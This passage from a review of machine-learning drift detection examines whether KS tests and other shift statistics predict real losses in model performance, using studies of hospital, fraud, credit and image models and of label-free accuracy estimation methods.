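None of these results would have been significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0023; the smallest was 0.006. Age produced the result at eight of the nine stages, and its p-value was below 0.23 at every stage, even before the simulated change began. The artificial respondents' ages probably differed slightly from those in the reference sample from the start. An alarm about age would have been unrelated to the failure.

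The simulation left the distribution of inputs unchanged, and the classifier computes its outputs from the inputs alone, so a test on those outputs would also have failed to detect the shift.

The same study shows that a concept shift can also be harmless. The researchers weakened the effects of four other important features by up to half, and none of these changes made precision fall below 70% for three steps in a row.

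### Retraining after KS alarms

An alarm that doesn't measure harm could still be useful if acting on it improves the model. In *Evaluating Data Drift Detection and Its Effects on Machine Learning System Performance*, Rocha and Braghetto (2026) tested this on 21 data streams, including insect-sensor readings, electricity prices and artificial data. Each stream arrived in batches of 1,000 to 2,500 records. If there was no alarm, a simple classifier called naive Bayes learned from the new batch, which was also added to the reference sample. After an alarm, it discarded what it had learned and started again from the current batch. A baseline classifier learned from every batch and never started again.

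Rocha and Braghetto scored the classifiers by F1 and AUC. F1 combines precision with the share of positives the model finds, and AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On average, classifiers that restarted after alarms beat the baseline on both. The KS test at α = 0.05 gave the best averages, ahead of two methods based on other distances. Rocha and Braghetto did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

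The alarms often came at the wrong time. In one artificial stream, the labelling rule changed three times while the input distribution stayed the same, so any alarm about the inputs was false. The monitors still raised alarms, but not specifically at the three changes.

Restarting may therefore help simply because it makes the classifier forget old data. A comparison with restarts on a fixed schedule, or at random times, would show whether the timing of the alarms matters, but Rocha and Braghetto compared the monitors only with one another and with a classifier that never restarted. The KS test caused the most restarts, but on another artificial stream the two methods that restarted less often scored higher. All the classifiers received the correct labels for each batch before the next one arrived, so the bank, which waits weeks for labels, could not use this procedure.

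Rocha and Braghetto shifted the inputs in known batches of four artificial streams. With batches of 2,500, the KS test at α = 0.05 flagged 86% to 100% of the shifted batches, but 28% to 43% of its alarms came in batches they counted as unshifted. Some of these alarms were probably correct, because the shifted batch becomes the new reference sample after an alarm, and the return to ordinary data is then another real change.

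The published rule for combining features contains a mistake. It raises an alarm when the smallest KS distance among the features exceeds the Bonferroni threshold, so it can detect a shift only if every feature has shifted. The usual rule takes the smallest p-value, which corresponds to the largest distance when the sample sizes are the same. In two of the artificial streams, only one feature changed at a time, and the published rule would almost never have detected that. Since the monitor flagged 58% to 93% of the shifted batches in those streams, the software probably used the largest distance.

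### One shift, two fraud models

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a natural shift in about 590,000 card payments, but had labels for all of them. Ozechi used the first 60% of the payments, in time order, as the reference sample and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 payments each. In each window, the KS test was significant for between 54% and 70% of the 376 features. With samples of this size, a KS distance of about 0.006 is enough for significance at α = 0.05, so many of these shifts may have been tiny, but the largest distance in each window was between 0.157 and 0.225.

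A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned to recognise fraud from the labels in the reference period. Its AUC did not fall significantly in any of the four windows. An isolation forest, which flags unusual payments without using labels, did much worse. Between the first and last windows, its F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at different detection rates, fell by 46%.

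Part of that decline reflects the drop in the fraud rate, because precision tends to fall when fraud is rarer. But the rate fell by only about 13%, from 4.32% to 3.75%. Outdated training data can't explain the rest, because isolation forests that Ozechi trained on the later windows declined by similar amounts. More likely, later frauds looked less unusual. The KS results were the same for both models, so a team could not have used them to tell which model was declining.

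### KS results and performance compared

| Experiment | Shift | KS result | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, COIL-100 | New viewing angles | Shift detected | Accuracy unharmed |
| Rabanser and colleagues, MNIST sixes | Different handwriting | p = 2.7 × 10^−10 | Judged harmless from a few labels |
| Rabanser and colleagues, altered MNIST | Rotation, movement and enlargement | Shift detected | Accuracy fell |
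| Tonguz and Taschin | New mix of traffic | No test; distance of 0.02 by a different formula | Travel time up 42% |
| *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* | Weaker link between a feature and the label | No feature significant after correction | Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 70.2% |
| Rocha and Braghetto | Changes in inputs, labelling rules or both | Alarms, some unrelated to changes in the labelling rule | Average F1 and AUC higher with restarts |
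| Ozechi, random forest | Later card payments | 54–70% of features significant | No significant fall in AUC |
| Ozechi, isolation forest | The same payments | The same | Precision–recall area fell by 46% |

This section omits many studies of drift detection because they measure only alarms. Singh, for example, did not record whether the rise in ages made any model's predictions worse.

### How common are harmless shifts?

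A single example can disprove a general rule, but we can't use the table to estimate what proportion of shifts in real use are harmless, because researchers chose most of the cases. Rabanser and colleagues used rotations of 10, 40 and 90 degrees. If they had used rotations of one, two and three degrees, far more of their shifts would probably have been harmless.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy under 14 known shifts and ran 15 existing label-free detectors on batches of 128 records. One shift, in census data, raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time. The paper classed seven of the 14 shifts as harmful because they lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. That limit was based on the statistical uncertainty of the accuracy measurements, not on how much loss would be acceptable. Four of the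 seven shifts classed as benign lowered accuracy by between 2.8 and 4.5 points, so a bank with a tolerance of two points would have called 11 of the 14 harmful.

How useful an alarm is to the bank depends on the proportion of shifts that are harmful. In this study, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised an alarm in 94% of runs on average for the harmful shifts and 83% for the others. If these rates hold elsewhere and half of all shifts are harmful, as in this collection, about 53% of the shifts that cause an alarm are harmful. If only one shift in ten is harmful, the figure is about 11%.

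## Observations from hospitals and other real data streams

Hospital and bank records are better evidence of what an alarm means in practice than experiments in which researchers choose the size of the shift, for example by rotating images of digits. The shifts in these records were not designed, and the labels eventually arrived. However, many studies of such records measure shift with methods other than the KS test, and few report the model's performance with a proper measure of uncertainty.

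### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network estimated the probability of 14 diagnoses for each image. The researchers measured the network's performance mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect.

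To look for drift, the researchers repeatedly drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the two. An autoencoder reduced each image to 512 numbers, to which they added the classifier's 14 outputs. They compared the two sets with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel-based test, and did not try the KS test. Their results support the general claim that inputs can shift while accuracy holds, but are not evidence about the KS test.

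The p-value fell below 0.05 some time after COVID-19 arrived, and again around the end of the first wave. The second drop is to be expected, because the reference period also moved forward and by then lay within the wave. The average AUROC over the 14 diagnoses stayed about the same throughout. The shift was certainly real, since radiologists could see that a once uncommon pattern of lung damage had become frequent, and fewer patients were coming in with other diseases.

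Kore and colleagues also resampled the records to create milder shifts, replacing between 5% and 50% of the current images with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, a significant result required replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35, 30% for patients over 65, and 40% for male patients. If half the patients were men to begin with, replacing 40% would raise their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value for male patients never fell below 0.1 at any replacement level up to 50%. The monitor that detected COVID-19 also used 500 images, so it would probably have missed a large change in the sex ratio.

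### What an average can hide

In the simulation that increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average AUROC, precision, recall and F1 all changed by less than 3%. The F1 scores for single diagnoses changed more. Averaging over 14 diagnoses can hide such changes. For example, if the AUROC for one diagnosis falls by 0.14 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.01. However, Kore and colleagues describe the scores for single diagnoses as very noisy, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

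The COVID-19 result has further limits. Kore and colleagues excluded diagnoses with too few cases from the average, so the average may not have covered the same diagnoses in every window. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its mistakes may have changed when the reports began to describe a new disease. The stable AUROC means that the model ranked the old findings about as well as before. It doesn't measure how well the model detected COVID-19, which was not one of the 14 diagnoses.

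Accuracy can be just as uninformative. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to find patients who are likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days, and calculates it for more than five million people a year. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, counted the tenth of patients with the highest scores as high-risk and compared the scores with what happened to the patients:

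| Per 10,000 patients | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, entered hospital or died | 182 | 142 |
| High-risk, did neither | 817 | 857 |
| Not high-risk, entered hospital or died | 194 | 154 |
| Not high-risk, did neither | 8,805 | 8,845 |

Accuracy, the sum of the first and last rows, was 89.87% in both years. But precision fell from 18.3% (95% confidence interval 17.5% to 19.1%) to 14.3% (13.6% to 15.0%), and false positives had risen by about 18,000 by 2020. Hospital admissions and deaths had become rarer while the score still flagged one patient in ten, so precision would probably have fallen even if the score had ranked patients just as well.

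Kolla and colleagues measured the change in each input by the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two averages expressed in standard deviations. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, including the numbers of office visits and hospital stays, and most of these shifts coincided with the pandemic. Rebuilding the model without the shifted and most influential inputs did not reduce the decline in its performance, so the shifts may not have caused the decline.

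At an emergency department in Western Australia, a model predicted which patients would be admitted. Its ranking of patients held up over time, but its probabilities became less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. They measured drift with the population stability index instead of the KS test. In all but one quarter, the index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25, which they count as a high degree of drift.

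The average AUROC over the six years was 0.875 (0.869 to 0.881), compared with 0.860 on the training data. The expected calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual admission rates, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. Bed managers would add up the probabilities to forecast how many beds they need, and these forecasts were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The error on the training data was only 0.04 beds, but that is not a fair baseline because a model fitted to those visits will match their total almost exactly. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would stay the same if every probability were halved.

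*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit scoring. The model still ranked applicants well, but its predicted probabilities no longer matched the default rate. Recalibration removed most of the mismatch. A lender that monitored only ranking quality could have charged many borrowers the wrong interest rate.

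### A surgical model before and during the pandemic

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, ran the KS test on a model's inputs and measured performance over the same periods. They trained 269 models to predict deaths in hospital after surgery, using records from a German university hospital. One input was the ASA score, which grades a patient's general health before an operation from I (healthy) to V (close to death).

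| | 2014–2019 | January–March 2020 | April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 102,666 | 4,802 | 2,251 |
| Deaths | 834 | 49 | 22 |
| Median age | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| ASA score of III or worse, where recorded | 20.5% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
| Published KS p-value for the ASA score | – | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.90 (validation set) | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mean area under the precision–recall curve | 0.12 (validation set) | 0.22 | 0.07 |

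Judging by the published p-values, the KS test worked very well as a monitor. None of the main inputs differed significantly from the reference data from January to March, when the models performed well, but nearly all did in April and May, when the models performed worse.

But the p-values for January to March do not fit the patient counts printed beside them. The share of patients with an ASA score of III or worse rose by six percentage points, so the KS distance is at least 0.06. With 72,042 and 4,019 recorded scores in the two samples, this gives a p-value of about 2 × 10^−12, but the published value is 1.000. The share of patients with no recorded score, which the models also used as an input, fell from 29.8% to 16.3%. The published p-value for that change is 0.999, and the correct one is below 10^−70.

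The inputs had therefore shifted before the pandemic reached the hospital, perhaps because record-keeping had improved since 2014, but the models' performance had not dropped. A team that ran the test correctly would have seen alarms in both periods. The size of the shift in the ASA score would not have distinguished the periods well either, since the KS distance was about 0.06 in the first and 0.075 in the second.

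The loss of performance is less certain than it looks. Kagerbauer and colleagues compared the models' scores before and during the pandemic with a paired t-test and found p < 0.001. But all 269 models were tested on the same 2,251 patients, so the test shows that the drop was consistent across models for those patients. It doesn't show that the models would have done worse on other patients. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.87 based on 22 deaths has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.97, which includes the earlier figure. The precision–recall area fell more strikingly, by about two-thirds, but that result depends on the same 22 deaths.

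An earlier study of deaths around surgery, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, also had few patients from the first wave. Its precision–recall results fell drastically, but the AUROC of one family of models hardly changed.

### Significant shifts in medical images

In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023) found that performance fell whenever they introduced a shift. Their model classifies chest X-rays by whether a feeding tube is in the right place. They trained versions on a narrow group of images, such as those of patients aged 62 to 76, and tested them on images from outside the group. To look for drift, they ran a KS test on the output probabilities of a random forest trained to recognise it.

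The p-value fell from 0.41 to below 0.001 for images from a different manufacturer's equipment, and it was also below 0.001 for younger and older patients. For emergency department images, it fell from 0.52 to about 0.05, which is barely significant. AUC was lower in all these cases.

Drozdov and colleagues chose which shifts to test by looking for the facts about each image that were most visible in the model's internal representation. Manufacturer, age and department together explained about 20% of the representation's variation, so they tested those three. A model trained on only one age group or one make of machine is also more likely to fail on others than a model trained on all of them. Their main test set had only 355 images, and the AUC for misplaced tubes had a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.83, so a small drop in performance would be hard to measure.

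Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to recognise diabetic eye disease, using a collection of 130,486 retinal images. Among patients with disease serious enough for referral, the share it detected (its sensitivity) ranged from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The study gives no confidence intervals. Judging by the published accuracy figures, only about 45 of the 261 test images in the Native American group showed such disease, so the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

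Koch and colleagues tried three tests for shift: KS tests on the model's output probabilities with a Bonferroni correction, a domain classifier, and a version of MMD with a learned kernel. They simulated shifts towards Latin American, White, African and Asian patients, but not towards the group with the lowest sensitivity (0.50) or the one with the highest (0.79). The gap between those two groups therefore shows that a change in the mix of patients could do harm, but not that a KS alarm accompanied any harm.

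For one of their other shifts, they report both KS results and model performance. When the current images came only from patients who also had other eye diseases, the KS tests detected the shift every time with as few as 100 images. The model's accuracy on these patients was 90%, compared with 94% overall, but its sensitivity rose from 0.66 to 0.82. A hospital most concerned about missed disease would consider this shift an improvement, while one that counts all errors equally and tolerates an accuracy drop of at most two percentage points would consider it harmful.

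When the current images came only from women, neither the KS tests nor the kernel test detected the shift, and the domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect it reliably. The model was as accurate for women as for all patients, so the KS tests' failure to detect the shift did no harm in this case.

### Moving a model between hospitals

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three databases of intensive-care patients, with 216,536 stays in total. HiRID is Swiss, while MIMIC-IV and eICU are American. The shift is between places rather than over time, but usefully, the same two datasets can be compared in both directions.

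KS tests comparing HiRID and eICU found differences at p < 0.01 for 19 of the 48 measurements taken during a stay, in all four of the summaries tested: mean, variance, minimum and maximum. A neural network trained on HiRID had an AUROC of 0.748 on HiRID's own test data and 0.610 on eICU. One trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.702 on eICU's own test data and 0.689 on HiRID. The KS results are the same whichever database comes first, but AUROC fell by 0.138 for the model trained on HiRID and by only 0.013 for the one trained on eICU.

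The number of significant features was also a poor guide to the size of the shift. MIMIC-IV and eICU, the two American databases, differed significantly on 29 features, the most of any pair, but only seven features had a medium or large difference by Cohen's d, a standardized mean difference. There were 18 such features between HiRID and MIMIC-IV, and 16 between HiRID and eICU. The American databases are larger, which probably explains why so many of their small differences were significant.

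Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They considered the KS test but chose MMD on the model's outputs after comparing several methods on artificial shifts. The shifts they detected came with a lower AUROC, a lower precision–recall area, or both. At one hospital, the numbers of two kinds of blood test changed, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks, and this caused no detectable shift.

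When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 0.26. The standard deviations they report, such as 0.03 for a fall of 0.12, come from training the model five times with different random starting points and do not include the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients.

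### Slow changes over several years

Sudden events such as a pandemic are easier to study than gradual change, but a few studies follow a model over several years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier patients.

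Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, tested whether shift was related to performance in hospital records from 2008 to 2019. They grouped the years by how similar the data were, without using the KS test, and then by how well models trained in one year predicted deaths in another. The two groupings were significantly related, and the main division in both came when the hospital changed from one international system of diagnosis codes to the next. This is good evidence that the new codes mattered, but it comes from essentially one event. The significance test treated the 12 years as independent, so any two things that changed once at about the same time would probably have passed it.

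*From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. AUROC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 on 5,882 new appointments. The inputs had also shifted: prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments to 5%, and clinics recorded the reason for a scan more often. The paper attributes part of the drop in AUROC to these changes. Another part may be due to model selection, because the researchers picked the model that did best in validation, and such a model usually does slightly worse on new data even without a shift.

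### Fraud, credit, electricity and language models

Outside medicine, the clearest published case with both KS results and labels is Ozechi's study of a card-payment stream, in which most features shifted significantly. A random forest's AUC was 0.009 to 0.027 higher than in the reference period in three of the four later windows, and 0.004 lower in the other.

*CredWise* (2026) compared loan data from 2007 to 2016 with data from 2017 and 2018. The share of available credit that borrowers were using had a population stability index of 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018. According to the paper, such drift alone does not establish that a model has become worse.

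NannyML published a small demonstration using electricity demand in Tetouan, Morocco. The company sells software that estimates model performance without labels, so it has an interest in showing that drift alarms are unreliable. It trained a model on data from January to mid-October 2017, used the following weeks as the reference sample, and monitored 4,463 ten-minute readings from December. The monitor raised alarms about temperature and humidity, the model's two most important inputs, but the prediction error stayed within its limits all month. NannyML does not say in the demonstration which statistical test the monitor used.

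These alarms correctly detected a harmless shift, since December was colder than October and November, although NannyML calls them false. The choice of reference sample probably explains them. The monitor compared December only with autumn, but the model's training data included cold weather from January and February.

There is little comparable evidence for language models. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a drift monitor for an application with hundreds of millions of users. Some of the features it tracks carry information about user satisfaction, but the paper leaves the comparison with measures of quality in live use to future work.

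### No detected loss is not the same as stability

"Performance did not change significantly" can mean that performance was stable, or that the study had too few labels to tell. Suppose the bank checks 500 labelled payments from last year and 500 from this year, and the model is 95% accurate on both. The estimated change is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. If the bank tolerates a loss of at most two points, it can't yet rule out an unacceptable loss. With 5,000 payments from each year, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 0.9 points, and the bank can rule one out.

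To demonstrate stability, a study must therefore set a tolerance in advance and show that all plausible losses fall within it. None of the studies above did this. Kore and colleagues describe the AUROC during COVID-19 as relatively stable, but they set no tolerance and did not test for equivalence. If a diagnosis is present in 5% of 500 images, an AUROC of 0.85 for it is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, so a serious decline could go unnoticed.

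Ozechi's random forest comes closer to showing that performance was stable. Even the window with the lowest fraud rate had about 1,850 frauds, enough to estimate AUC to within roughly 0.01 if the payments are independent. The largest estimated loss was 0.004, so a loss of more than 0.02 is unlikely. The strongest evidence of stability comes from the veterans' risk score, where data from five million patients allow accuracy to be estimated to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the score's precision fell substantially, which a team checking only accuracy could miss.

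Having far more inputs than labels makes "shift without loss" easier to find than it should be. A bank may have 100,000 payments a day to test for shift but only a few hundred reliable labels, so it will detect tiny changes in the inputs and miss moderate changes in accuracy. Even if the model had become worse, we would often expect such data to produce a significant KS test and a non-significant change in accuracy.

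### Which cases become known

We can't estimate from these studies how often a detected shift is harmful, because they aren't a random sample of the models in use. Many of them cover the pandemic, when researchers already knew that something had changed and roughly when. Ordinary years get less attention. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline in the veterans' score between 2016 and 2018, but they mention this only in passing in a paper about drift. A model that fails makes a more interesting article than one that keeps working, while a company that sells an alternative to drift alarms has an incentive to publicise harmless shifts. Organisations also rarely publish what their own monitors find. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that few recent reports describe monitoring systems in operation.

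Retraining hides some of the harm that a shift causes. Williams and colleagues found that retraining every six months reduced the average error in the bed forecast from 7.4 to 4.0 a day and the calibration error from 0.047 to 0.026. A hospital that retrained on this schedule would see only the smaller errors and might conclude that the shift in its patients had done little damage. The researchers saw the larger errors because they kept the original model running for comparison.

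Acting on a model's predictions can also distort the data used to judge it. If staff telephone patients who are predicted to miss their scan, some who would have missed it will attend, and correct warnings will look like mistakes. The MRI study avoided this in its 13-month trial by running the model without acting on its predictions. Lenders have a related problem because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

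Late labels can make a model look better or worse than it is. Until a cardholder complains, the bank records a missed fraud as a genuine payment that the model classified correctly, so measured accuracy on recent payments is too high. The bank may also record a flagged fraud as genuine for a while, which makes measured precision too low.

Even prompt and correct labels can give a misleading error rate if the sample no longer matches the current patients. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once the mix of its patients. If the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and the patient mix reverses, the measured error rate stays at 9.2% while the true rate rises to 18.8%.

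## Whether a drift score predicts the loss of accuracy

One harmless shift, such as the new viewing angles in COIL-100, shows only that a change in the data need not reduce accuracy. A drift score would still be a useful warning if larger scores usually came with larger drops in accuracy. To test this, researchers compute a score for each of many datasets without using the labels, then use the labels to measure a model's true accuracy and check how well the score predicted it.

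Some studies report the rank correlation between the drift score and accuracy, which is −1 if accuracy always falls as the score rises and 0 if there is no tendency either way. The average gap between predicted and true accuracy is more useful to someone with a fixed tolerance, such as a bank that accepts a loss of two percentage points. A method is worth using only if its gap is smaller than the gap from assuming that accuracy has not changed.

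### Distances under artificial and natural shifts

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, found a very strong correlation between drift score and accuracy. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on photographs of 12 kinds of object. They then made 3,000 digit datasets and 1,600 photograph datasets from labelled images that the classifiers had not seen. For each dataset, they replaced the backgrounds and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or altered brightness.

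Their score was the Fréchet distance, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of two sets of features:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features came from the classifier's second-to-last layer, so the distance depended partly on the model, unlike a KS distance between raw inputs. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs.

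Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line to the artificial datasets and used it to predict accuracy on five real ones. They also trained a neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the means and the covariances.

| Real dataset | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
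| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |

The line predicts lower accuracy at larger distances, but it puts the three photograph datasets in exactly the wrong order, so their accuracy must have risen with distance. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's photographs have simple backgrounds, which makes them very different from the training photographs but easy to classify. Three datasets are too few to estimate a correlation, but this pattern is consistent with the covariance identity, because a shift towards easy inputs raises accuracy. The correlation of −0.91 is probably due largely to how the artificial datasets were made, since a stronger distortion makes an image both less like the training data and harder to recognise.

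Later work confirmed that accuracy is easier to predict under artificial shifts than under real ones. In *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021), the typical prediction error was as low as 1.28 percentage points on artificially corrupted images, but always above 7 on a collection of real images.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, compared several distances on artificial and natural shifts, using a range of networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted the relationship between each distance and accuracy on one group of artificial corruptions, then tested it on other corruptions and on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches.

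On the new corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 33 points for assuming no change. On the natural shifts, no distance did better than the model's average confidence, which was off by 9.2 points and needed no fitting. The best distance was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which was off by about 10 points. Distances based on a domain classifier were not significantly better than assuming no change, which was off by 23 points. The best predictor was the *change* in average confidence, with an error of 5.0 points.

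None of these comparisons included the KS distance. They test the broader idea that the distance between distributions predicts accuracy, and the distances they included had the advantage of being computed from the classifier's own features.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. Suppose the bank's model scores five payments and predicts fraud whenever the probability is above 0.5:

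| Payment | Probability of fraud | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Genuine | 0.98 |
| B | 0.10 | Genuine | 0.90 |
| C | 0.30 | Genuine | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | Fraud | 0.60 |
| E | 0.95 | Fraud | 0.95 |

The average confidence is 4.13/5 = 82.6%, which is the estimated accuracy. The same probabilities also give estimates of other measures, such as precision. Of the two payments marked as fraud, the expected number of real frauds is 0.60 + 0.95 = 1.55, so the estimated precision is 1.55/2 = 77.5%.

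Neural networks are usually overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. The bank can correct for that with the difference of confidences, which did best in Guillory and colleagues' comparison. Suppose the model was 90% accurate on the reference sample, with an average confidence of 93%. Confidence has since fallen by 10.4 points, to 82.6%, so the simplest version subtracts 10.4 from 90 and estimates an accuracy of 79.6%. A more elaborate version uses artificial shifts to estimate how much accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls.

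Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference data, here 90%.
2. Find the confidence that 90% of the reference predictions exceed. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. Count the share of current predictions above that threshold. Four of the five payments exceed 0.65, so the estimate is 80%.

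The method does not assume that predictions above the threshold are right and those below it wrong. It assumes only that the share above the threshold continues to match the accuracy after the shift. Garg and colleagues compared it with the two simpler methods, after recalibrating each model on reference data. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold |
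|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

Recalibration mattered a great deal. Without it, average confidence on ImageNet's natural shifts was wrong by 18.1 points. The last row covers images from subgroups that were missing from the training data, as when a classifier trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. On these images, even the threshold method was wrong by 14.5 points.

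### Recalibrating for the new mix of inputs

A model calibrated on the reference sample may not be calibrated on the current window, even under pure covariate shift. Suppose that among the reference payments to which the bank's model gave a 30% probability of fraud, like payment C, half were grocery payments, of which 20% were fraudulent, and half were travel payments, of which 40% were. The score was right on average. If these travel payments become 1.5 times as common and these grocery payments half as common, the true fraud rate rises to 35%, but the score is still 30%.

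Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE. They train a domain classifier. If it gives a reference input the probability h of being current, the estimated density ratio is

w(x) = (n/m) · h/(1 − h),

where n and m are the sizes of the reference sample and the current window. They then use the reference labels, weighted by w, to learn what fraud rate each score now corresponds to. Finally, they average the corrected confidences over the current window. In the example, the confidence for payment C falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and the estimated accuracy from 82.6% to 81.6%.

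Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, using five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model. They trained each model on data from 2015, used 2016 as the reference period, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After they removed unsuitable cases, 959 combinations of model and dataset remained, with 36,557 batches. They divided the error of each estimate by the standard deviation in performance expected from chance alone in a batch of that size. For a model that is 80% accurate, that standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points.

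| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Confidence calibrated on the reference sample | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Reference errors weighted by w | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even a method that returned each model's true accuracy would have an error of about 0.8, because the measured accuracy of 2,000 predictions varies by chance. PAPE could therefore improve little further on accuracy, but it was only slightly better than weighting the reference errors directly. The threshold method, which worked well on images, was barely better than assuming no change, and for AUC and F1 it was worse. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, also found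 on synthetic data that the ranking of such methods depends heavily on the case.

Three of PAPE's four authors worked for a company with a commercial interest in the result. NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels* promotes the method as an alternative to measuring drift.

### Drift scores against confidence estimates

In *I ran 580 model-dataset experiments*, Viquez (2024) tested whether a combination of drift scores could perform as well as these estimates. Viquez worked for NannyML but did not disclose this in the article. The experiments used the same source of census data as the PAPE study, so they are not an independent replication.

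For each monitored model, Viquez computed several drift scores, including KS results for single features and a domain classifier's score for all the features together. Viquez then fitted regressions relating these scores to the model's AUC in the reference period, and used them to predict AUC in the later period. PAPE gave the best predictions, followed by calibrated confidence without reweighting. The third-best method was to assume that AUC would not change, which on average predicted AUC slightly better than the best regressions on drift scores.

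The drift scores were at a disadvantage, however, because a regression can learn what a harmful shift looks like only if harmful shifts occurred in the reference period. If performance barely changed during that period, the regression had little but noise to learn from. Guillory and colleagues dealt with this problem by training on artificial shifts. Viquez's result is good evidence against training on an ordinary reference period, but a regression trained on more varied shifts might do better.

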